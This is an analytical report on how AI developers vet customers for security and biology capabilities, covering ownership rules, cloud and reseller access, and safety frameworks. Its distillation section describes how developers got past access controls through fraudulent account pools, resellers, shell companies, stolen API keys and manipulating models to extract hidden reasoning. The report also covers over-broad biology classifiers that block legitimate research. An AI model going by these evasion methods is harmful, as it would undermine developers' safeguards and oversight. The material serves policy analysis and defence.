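Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it, and this is the weakest point in the argument. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. In October, when it launched a wider defence effort called the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) admitted that despite Glasswing "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The security experts in Todd's report also see fixing flaws as the hard part.

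TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) cites an estimate by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, that attackers exploit a flaw on average seven days before a patch exists. Google's response is to have the model write the patch as well, and Flynn says that CodeMender can produce a tested patch in minutes instead of weeks. When TechRepublic examined the earlier pilot, however, Google had not published how many of the tool's patches programmers accepted or how often the patches broke something else.

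The companies do not claim that vetting prevents all misuse. OpenAI tells applicants that its questions "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio called Daybreak's two tiers "a good first step", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Imperfect vetting can still give defenders enough of a head start if it slows attackers down until the worst flaws are repaired.

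### Small and foreign defenders

One objection to vetted access is that it excludes most defenders. TechRepublic raised this about Google's July pilot, noting that most organisations could not use the model and that Google had published no selection criteria. In June, Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, at most 0.1% of that number.

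Choosing partners by how many people an attack on them could affect makes sense if places are scarce, but it favours institutions that already have large security teams. A town's water company faces the same attackers with fewer people to stop them.

The companies have responded mainly by offering small defenders the models' output. Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model, while someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do little harm with it. It therefore let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October it added free scans for open-source projects. Google lets any Cloud customer run CodeMender with its public models, and it has put $36 million into 35 clinics that give hands-on security help to hospitals, schools and utilities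 in the US.

This is a good answer for the water company, which wants its flaws repaired and doesn't want to write exploits. It doesn't help the bug hunter in Nairobi, whose work is steering a model towards things nobody has thought of. An individual tier would suit her better. OpenAI put "democratizing cyber defense" first among the five pillars of the action plan it published in April. Blue is open to individuals, but OpenAI's latest models keep their full safeguards at that level. Anthropic's Defense Access includes its latest Mythos model.

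Defenders outside the US face a further difficulty at OpenAI, which is more restrictive about location than Anthropic or Google. Besides the regional limits on Daybreak, FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that the company is tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". Anthropic promised in June to expand Glasswing overseas, and no published nationality requirement was found for its Cyber Verification Program. Google describes its 650 partners as global.

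Anthropic's top tier is the hardest case. If Brazil's grid operator wanted to use Claude to test whether someone could black out São Paulo, it would have to show Anthropic what it plans to attack and why the lower tier is not enough. Anthropic would review the application together with the US government, and the operator may reasonably not want a foreign government to know where it thinks its grid is weak. Its alternative is Red Team Access, which does not involve that review but may block the tests it needs.

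## Vetted access to biology capabilities

Biologists go through a different approval process than security researchers do. Anthropic runs the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. OpenAI has one approval route for biologists using its general-purpose models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for life-science research. Google's Fairwind Program is for security teams, and it is unclear whether Google has an equivalent for biologists.

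### Why the safeguards block ordinary research

Some medical research involves the same steps as making a weapon. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the parts of a snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which adds that skilled attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

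Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for topics the company wants to restrict. When a classifier flags a biology question, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills. At launch, Anthropic set the classifier to flag almost all biology requests, so even a harmless health question could trigger it. The alternative was to delay Fable 5's release by weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

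After Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later gave the 85% figure only for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, which would make the overall reduction smaller.

Neither version of the figure helps a professional biologist much. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus after the update. Anthropic treats these subjects as dual-use and means to block them, so a vaccine researcher's blocked question is not a false positive by its definition.

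### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic was already planning a biology programme when it released Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that selected researchers would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The programme Anthropic later built is more restrictive. Members get biology safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place, so members still cannot use Mythos to write an exploit, for example. The Fable 5.1 announcement does not list which biology requests remain blocked for members.

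The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design test and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. The inclusion of Opus could therefore matter more than it seems, since an approved biologist would lose little by using it for that task.

Anthropic has widened access in stages. Its *Expanding support for scientists*, from 27 August 2026, announced the first participants, whom the company had enrolled in partnership with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out soon afterwards, only a group of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic was working with the government to add foreign ones. Anthropic invites life-science researchers to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, released in November, and mentions no limit by country. It sometimes calls the users "life scientists" and sometimes "vetted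 organizations", so it is unclear whether a researcher can apply alone.

Neither the Mythos 5.1 announcement nor the Mythos 5.2 page specifies what identity, institutional or biosafety evidence an applicant must supply. Anthropic can require its general ID and business checks for certain capabilities, so they probably apply here. Those checks would show that a laboratory exists, but not that it handles viruses safely.

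Anthropic also retains members' data for 30 days by default. Some customers in the security programme can keep an exemption, but the Mythos 5.2 page lists no such exemption for members. A drug company might hesitate to send unpublished compounds on those terms. Anthropic is building a system that would leave the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

### OpenAI's routes for biologists

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind to selected enterprise customers in April 2026. The model helps with tasks such as planning experiments and working out why one failed. OpenAI reserved access for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security and governance controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Buying a subscription does not automatically give customers access, according to OpenAI's undated help page,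 *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use the model if they are building tools to prepare for biological threats, under an initiative described in its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The reasoning resembles the case for Project Glasswing, in that defenders get the strongest model early.

Laboratories that don't need GPT-Rosalind can ask for fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, also undated, sets out the requirements in most detail. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with the organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the organisation's mission. A vaccine company that asks about viral proteins would meet this requirement much more easily than a paint manufacturer.

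The contract deals at length with the risk that an approved organisation's staff will misuse the model. It mentions channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. The organisation names someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must cover the costs if their breach of the terms leads a third party to make a claim against OpenAI.

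OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* may describe the same scheme under another name. The program offers a "less restricted version" of OpenAI's services to select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls when deciding whether to grant access.

| | Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program, November 2026 | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research, undated | OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind, undated |
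|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | General-purpose models | GPT-Rosalind |
| Who may apply | Life-science researchers | Organisations | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements; laboratories at US universities by a separate route |
| Evidence of purpose | Not stated in the Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 announcements | Research purpose that fits the institution's mission; further documents if OpenAI asks | Legitimate research of public benefit |
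| Limits after approval | Biology safeguards for professional use; all others unchanged | Only the uses in the approved application | Approved users, in the workspaces and products that OpenAI approves |

### Biosafety committees and testing certificates

A security firm can support its application with a testing certificate or a public record of flaws it has found. A laboratory's nearest equivalent is its biosafety oversight. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires many of the institutions it supports to register a biosafety committee with it and report changes every year. The rule applies to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, which covers most genetic engineering (NIH, 2026).

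A committee's approval is better evidence of purpose than a hacking certificate, because the committee has reviewed a particular piece of research and could have refused it, while the certificate shows only skill. But the committee reviews laboratory work, not requests to a chatbot, so a group that designs proteins entirely on a computer might never come before one. A start-up that takes no NIH money might not either.

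A group that studies an unmodified virus from patients may also fall outside the current rule. In August 2026 NIH proposed extending the rule to toxins and to natural pathogens that infect people. Each institution would have to give NIH a written assurance that it follows the policy, and list its committee's current members on its website. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. An AI company could then ask for the approved assurance and compare the names on an application with the published list.

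A penetration test is legitimate because the owner of the computers agrees to it. A bank that agrees to an attack on its own computers will also bear much of the loss if the test goes wrong. Even a well-documented committee cannot give this kind of permission for work on a virus, because nobody can agree on behalf of everyone who might catch it.

### A university virology group

A hypothetical professor at a state university in Ohio leads a group of six. They alter influenza viruses to learn how the viruses escape antibodies, and want an AI model to help plan experiments for a better vaccine. NIH funds the work, and the university has a registered biosafety committee.

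Without approval, most of the professor's questions to Fable will be passed to Opus. In August, Anthropic set aside 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists, so she could get her group free Claude subscriptions for a year. To qualify, she would have to verify that she leads a research group at an academic or non-profit institution. That check doesn't lift the biology safeguards, so she would still have to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. It would make sense to have the committee's approval ready, although Anthropic may not ask for it.

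A professor who runs a laboratory at a US university can apply for GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's route for such laboratories. If she prefers the general-purpose models, she probably can't complete the application alone, because few professors are allowed to sign contracts for their university. The university's lawyers would have to consider the promise to cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI exempts government bodies from this promise if the law forbids them to make it. The university would also need to appoint someone to oversee access. If a student lent his login to a friend, the university would have a day to report it.

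She would have to ask Google whether it offers anything similar.

The same group in São Paulo would find this harder. OpenAI's academic route to GPT-Rosalind is for US universities, so the Brazilian group would need its university to hold an Enterprise or Business agreement. Anthropic's programme began with American organisations only, and Anthropic doesn't say in its invitation to apply for Mythos 5.2 how it treats foreign ones. Developers also couldn't use NIH registration to vet the group unless its university received NIH money.

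### Researchers' complaints and the case for strict vetting

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions drew a swift backlash when Fable 5 came out, although the critics it mentions were AI researchers, not biologists. Anthropic and OpenAI largely accept the complaint. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

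The loss to these researchers could be considerable. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent typically in the field. The benefit to patients is less certain. Axios noted in April that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually come before approval.

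Neither company appears to have published how many laboratories it has approved or rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether vetted access has solved the problem for most virologists or only a few.

The argument for strict vetting is that one wrong approval could do great damage. Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help towards a biological weapon, including abilities they could not find elsewhere. A software company can sometimes patch a flaw within days of learning about it, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes far longer. A company that accepts this argument will turn away some honest laboratories to avoid approving one dangerous applicant.

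How many honest laboratories Anthropic should turn away depends on how dangerous its models are, and outsiders have little evidence to judge that by. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to test for several other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The critique asks for one, which seems reasonable when the judgement keeps a whole profession off Anthropic's best models. An independent review might also find that the safeguards are too loose rather than too strict.

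Institutional vetting should work best against someone acting alone, who has no laboratory, committee or colleagues to vouch for them. It is weaker against a government. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could put forward a real institute with qualified staff and its own biosafety committee, much as the Russian operation in Latin America hired real researchers. Starting with American organisations reduces that risk but shuts out the virologists in São Paulo.

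More than 100 scientists have proposed tighter limits on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems, Axios reported. A model trained without such data might be less useful to an attacker, whether or not the developer knew who the user was. The limits could also make open-weight models safer, which vetting cannot do. But the limits might make models worse at the work the Ohio group wants to do.

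## Ownership, location and access through other companies

A customer can pass every identity and purpose check and still belong to a company the developer refuses to serve. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their services to certain countries. Anthropic also turns away companies with majority owners in unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. These rules are hardest to enforce when the customer reaches the model through a cloud platform or a reseller, because another company then holds the account.

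### Where a customer is and who owns it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each keep a list of supported countries, and customers elsewhere have no access even if no law forbids the sale. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic excludes China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and that OpenAI also bars the first three. Google's AI Studio redirects developers in unsupported places to a page of available regions.

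When OpenAI verifies an ID, it also requires the document to come from a country it accepts. Someone living in a supported country could therefore have a passport that OpenAI does not accept.

Anthropic added its ownership rule on 4 September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that businesses from China and other restricted places had kept using Claude through subsidiaries registered abroad. Anthropic now bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, including any that is more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered there.

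Anthropic had already barred companies based in China, and its 2025 policy change extended the bar to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, such as in London or Singapore. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstated the change by calling it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

| Company and date of the rule | Location | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
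| Anthropic, 4 September 2025 | No use in unsupported regions | No organisation under the control of an unsupported region, including through a stake of more than 50% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No use in unsupported countries; tighter limits on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions" for its strongest cyber models | No published ownership threshold found |
| Google, undated | AI Studio only in available regions | No published ownership threshold found |
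| SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | Sanctions clause | Customer promises that nobody who owns at least half of it is under sanctions |

OpenAI's 2026 wording, which the FIDO Alliance reported, is harder to apply than Anthropic's. An "entity" could be high-risk because of its owners, its location or something it did, and a customer cannot tell from the phrase alone whether it qualifies.

Anthropic's main argument for looking at ownership is that authoritarian governments can legally compel a company to share data or help their intelligence services. A subsidiary's staff may be honest and still have to obey a parent under such an order. The objection is that a headquarters address is a crude guide to risk. The rule excludes a games studio in Helsinki if a Chinese company owns 60% of it, but the ownership threshold alone does not exclude a weapons supplier if the Chinese company's stake is 40%.

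### A Singapore subsidiary

Suppose a software firm in Singapore has 40 staff, all of whom work there. Its founders own 30% of the firm, and a holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the other 70%. A technology group in Shenzhen owns all of the holding company.

Anthropic's rule excludes this firm because the Shenzhen group indirectly owns 70% of it. If the group cut its stake to 45%, the firm would pass the numerical test but could still fail the broader test of control, for example if the group kept the right to appoint most of the directors. An equal joint venture would also pass the numerical test, which excludes a firm only if the stake is more than half.

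The rule is less clear for longer chains of companies. If the group owned 60% of the holding company and the holding company owned 60% of the firm, the group's share of the firm's profits would be only 36%, but it could outvote the other owners at both levels. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether to multiply the percentages or go by voting control, though its emphasis on control suggests the second.

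OpenAI and Google have published no threshold that would exclude the firm from ordinary use. However, OpenAI could reject an application for its vetted cyber access if it regards the firm as high-risk.

Anthropic's own business check might not reveal the problem, because the firm's details and its representative's ID would be genuine and the published list of what to prepare doesn't include information about owners. A company register might list the Cayman holding company as a shareholder, but someone would then have to find out who owned the holding company.

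Even a US bank's questions about beneficial owners might not reveal the Shenzhen group. If the group were a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, no individual would reach the bank's 25% threshold, and the bank might record only the firm's managing director. To enforce its rule, Anthropic needs to know where the controlling company is headquartered, rather than which people own it.

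As published, the rule depends heavily on customers excluding themselves. It also gives Anthropic grounds to close an account if it learns about the parent company some other way.

### The distillation cases of 2026

Anthropic has published three sets of accusations against Chinese AI developers, all involving distillation through fraudulent accounts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and MiniMax's shares of the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier. In a June letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the technology group Alibaba, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven developers.

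| Firm | Published | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of a total of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, within the same total |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of the same total |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April–5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
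| Alibaba | September | May–July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | September | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
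| SenseTime and MiniMax | September | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

The accounts also seem to have become much busier. In the February cases, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges in total. At Alibaba's peak, about 3,500 accounts handled nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. An account that busy should be easier to notice, but banning it may not achieve much. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another.

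Most of these developers reached Claude through resellers that open accounts under false identities or use stolen payment details and API keys. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Even if Anthropic had known the account holder's real name, it would not have known whose requests it was answering.

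Most of the 5,380 accounts that carried Moonshot's requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a rule based on location alone would not have blocked them. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose its parent, so an ownership check based only on the shell's registered name would not have revealed the connection.

Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own models' output. The people who wrote these requests did not know they were using an American model. They included someone Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency. Checks on the account holders would not have identified either of them.

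SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. This is even harder for an identity check to address, because those users could all have been genuine.

OpenAI published its own case on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated the models' responses and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot.

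### The replies and the strength of the evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June or September. Internazionale carried the September Reuters story as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

China's commerce ministry replied on the industry's behalf in July, after US officials said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model relied on distillation. The ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide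 and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's (2026) report for the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and distils its own models. It objects to developers doing this covertly, without permission and through false identities, so defending the technique does not answer its complaint about the accounts.

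The demand for evidence is more serious. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw no proof of distillation in the model and that some credited its technical innovations. Anthropic has since published much more detail, but outsiders cannot repeat its analysis. In February, it identified the firms from network addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It also matched some of that data to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

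The US government backed the accusations in September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and listed Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets.

Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They write that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3, while Anthropic says the campaigns it traced to Chinese developers targeted its Opus models.

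Anthropic could directly observe the traffic volume and the fraudulent accounts, so those are the best-supported parts of its case. It had to infer which firms were responsible, and how much the distillation improved their models is even less certain.

### What changed in verification

After the February cases, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It did not describe the new evidence it required.

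By September, Anthropic had also introduced identity checks for users whose activity shows signs of reselling Claude without permission or using it from an unsupported country. Its systems can require these users to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail to do so. Its help page on verification does not mention the ban.

A document check should make a network of 3,500 accounts much more expensive to run. It does less to prevent the use of a stolen API key, because the key belongs to a real customer who may already have passed the check.

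An ID check is also a poor test of location. If a Portuguese consultant opens Claude from a hotel in Shanghai and Anthropic asks for her ID, her passport proves who she is but not where she lives or whether she has gone home. Anthropic does not explain what other evidence would show that she is entitled to keep the account.

The US agencies instead recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation. This could spoil the data without alerting the people collecting it. Honest customers under suspicion would also get worse answers, and they would have no reason to appeal because, unlike customers asked to verify their identity, they would not know that something was wrong.

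### Customers who arrive through a cloud platform

When a business uses Claude or an OpenAI model through a cloud platform, the cloud company opens the account and takes the payment. What Anthropic or OpenAI sees depends on how the platform passes on requests and records. According to the US agencies, Chinese developers have used cloud providers and also third-party aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one account. Some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user.

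For vetted cyber access, Anthropic deals with this gap by checking the cloud customer itself. Its October 2026 procedure has four main steps:

1. The applicant opens a free Anthropic account and signs in to the company's Verification Portal.
2. It links its cloud account by running a command that proves it has administrator rights there.
3. It applies through the portal and goes through the same identity or business check as a direct customer.
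4. After approval, an administrator turns on the access tier for the linked account.

Access to Mythos on a cloud platform starts about five business days after approval. Anthropic attaches the approval to the organisation rather than to one cloud account, and the organisation can link more accounts without applying again.

Besides identifying the customer, Anthropic needs records for monitoring. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the customer must switch on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location. By default, the programme requires Anthropic's staff to review the requests that its software flags, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet allow this. Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from data retention. It plans to admit more through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the data in cloud storage they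 control.

OpenAI also offers Daybreak on Bedrock, but only with older models on its published list. The company's overview does not explain who verifies Bedrock customers or how OpenAI links their approval to their Amazon accounts.

| Route | Anthropic's vetted cyber access, 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's vetted cyber access, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Only customers exempt from data retention | Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol; Red with GPT-5.6 Cyber |
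| Claude Platform on AWS | All tiers | Not applicable |
| Google Cloud | All tiers; data sharing required on the Agent Platform | No published route found |
| Microsoft Foundry | All tiers | No published route found |
| Third-party platforms | Defense and Red Team, through a link from the platform | Only through OpenAI's partner programme |

Anthropic's route for third-party platforms works much like the cloud route. The platform gives its customer an enrolment link, and the customer then goes through Anthropic's own verification, so the platform does not have to collect passports or run checks that Anthropic would have to trust.

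Google avoids the problem in its Fairwind Program because it owns both the model and the cloud, and Google DeepMind takes applications through Google Cloud's account teams.

### Resale and services built for clients

Any business that builds an app on an API lets other people use a model indirectly, and developers generally welcome this. Reselling access is different because the buyer can send almost any request while the developer sees only the reseller's account. It is more dangerous when the reseller has vetted access, because the buyer would get weaker safeguards without being vetted.

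OpenAI bans reselling, proxying or embedding Daybreak access, but its partner programme exempts approved companies. Google forbids its partners from sharing, redistributing or selling their access. Anthropic requires companies that want to serve clients to go through a second approval process, which they can enter only after being approved for internal use. They must apply separately for each service or product.

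Anthropic's rules for security firms depend on how much control their clients have over the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and send the client finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for what it calls a constrained product, which clients operate themselves without directing the model or seeing its raw answers. Such a product can use only Defense Access, with data retention on. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients write their own prompts.

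For example, a firm could apply to sell a tool that scans a client's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. If the firm added a chat box that let clients question the model, the tool would no longer qualify.

The applicant must explain who will use the product and name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic's instructions do not require the applicant to verify each client's identity or owners. A hostile client could therefore sign up, but it would have trouble steering Claude towards an attack. It could still submit someone else's code and misuse the list of flaws, so the applicant has good reason to check that its clients own the code they submit.

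A company that serves clients without this approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose access. Every user on a Team plan automatically gets Defense Access, so a company on that plan cannot reserve it for internal work. Anthropic tells the company not to use that organisation to serve customers until it has approval.

### Who is responsible for the check

If the Singapore firm bought Claude through Amazon instead, Amazon would know who pays the bill, but the ownership rule is Anthropic's. Amazon's terms require Claude customers to cooperate if Anthropic asks about their identity and use, though Anthropic would need some reason to ask. Anthropic's 2025 announcement does not make either company responsible for tracing a cloud customer's owners, so each could assume the other had done it.

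In banking, the FATF's *Recommendation 17* allows a bank to rely on another institution to identify a customer and its beneficial owner, and to establish the purpose of the account. The bank must obtain that information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. It must also make sure the other institution is regulated and supervised. The bank remains responsible if the check turns out to be wrong, and it cannot use this arrangement to hand over its continuing duty to monitor the account.

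Anthropic's process for vetted access is stricter than that in one respect, because Anthropic verifies the customer itself instead of relying on the cloud provider. Ordinary cloud access is looser. We found no published rule requiring Amazon, Google or Microsoft to pass a customer's identity documents or ownership details to the developer, or assigning fault if nobody collected them.

Resellers and aggregators further weaken the comparison with banks. In the Xiaomi case, people wrote to Xiaomi's model, often through a routing service. Xiaomi saved the conversations and sent them to Claude through a network of resellers. A bank could not rely on an unsupervised intermediary anywhere in such a chain, but an AI developer may not know the chain exists.

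The US agencies want developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare suspicious activity so that they can detect a campaign spread across several of them. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers. Such sharing could expose a network of accounts much sooner, but someone would still have to find out who owns the company behind it.

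## What each company has promised in public and what the law requires

Neither of OpenAI's two published safety frameworks commits it to checking any customer's identity. One lists KYC among the safeguards OpenAI might use for a dangerous model. The other, written to satisfy laws in California and the EU, does not mention customer identity checks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used similarly loose wording in 2025 versions of their frameworks, which they have since replaced. The checks that customers face are based mainly on contracts and help pages, which are far easier to change than laws.

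### Which statements are hardest to change

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, so by that count at least eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the pledge.

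California has since given these documents legal force through Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires a large developer to publish a framework and "comply with" it. The company writes the framework itself, but each promise in it is legally binding until the company removes it.

From firmest to weakest, the public statements rank roughly as follows:

| Kind of statement | Example | Who can change it | Notice |
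|---|---|---|---|
| Law | California's duty to publish and follow a framework | The legislature | A new law has to pass first |
| Contract | Anthropic's commercial terms | Anthropic, which can also end the contract | 30 days to end it for any reason |
| Framework written for regulators | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | OpenAI, with board oversight of material changes | None in advance; OpenAI publishes material changes within 30 days afterwards |
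| Voluntary framework | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No notice period in the framework |
| Voluntary pledge | The Seoul commitments | Each signatory decides whether to keep its word | None needed |
| Help page | OpenAI's page on organisation verification | OpenAI | None |

A contract is one of the stronger forms of commitment, but it mostly binds the customer. For example, a clause in Anthropic's terms allows the company to ask API customers who they are and what they are doing, but does not require it to ask.

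The help pages are the most specific statements and the easiest to change. They list the documents a customer needs and how many accounts one person may verify, but these details change often. OpenAI postponed its hardware-key deadline for security researchers twice in 2026, and it stopped naming the models that require organisation verification.

### How KYC enters OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

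OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. KYC comes in near the end of a longer process:

1. OpenAI tests a new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. If the model reaches the "High" level in either of the first two areas, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. In biology, High means that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.
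3. OpenAI argues that its safeguards are sufficient by making one or more of three claims for each way someone could cause the harm. It can claim that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it.
4. An appendix gives examples of safeguards that could support each claim. For the third, which OpenAI calls "trust-based access", they include "KYC and identity verification to enable traceability". They also include KYC strong enough to keep a banned user from opening new accounts at scale.
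5. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI can leave out KYC at the third step if the first two claims are strong enough. It also says its examples are not a "definitive or comprehensive list" of the safeguards it will use.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post from 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. Customers can still use Astra without applying for Daybreak, because the standard safeguards stay on. OpenAI therefore appears to rely on refusals and monitoring for the public, and to require extra trust only from customers whose safeguards it weakens.

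OpenAI stated that principle more clearly in an April 2026 announcement than in its framework. It offered extra tiers of access to users "willing to work with OpenAI to authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders", and reserved its specialised cyber model for the highest tiers. OpenAI could redesign the programme at any time, as it did in August.

The framework does not cover many of OpenAI's other checks, such as those on users' ages or on countries where OpenAI refuses to sell. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to usage policies and investigations. OpenAI could drop an ID check for using an image model without breaking any promise in the framework, because that check has little to do with preventing harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

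The framework is also fairly easy to change. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, but it cannot block a decision by the chief executive, although the board can. OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year.

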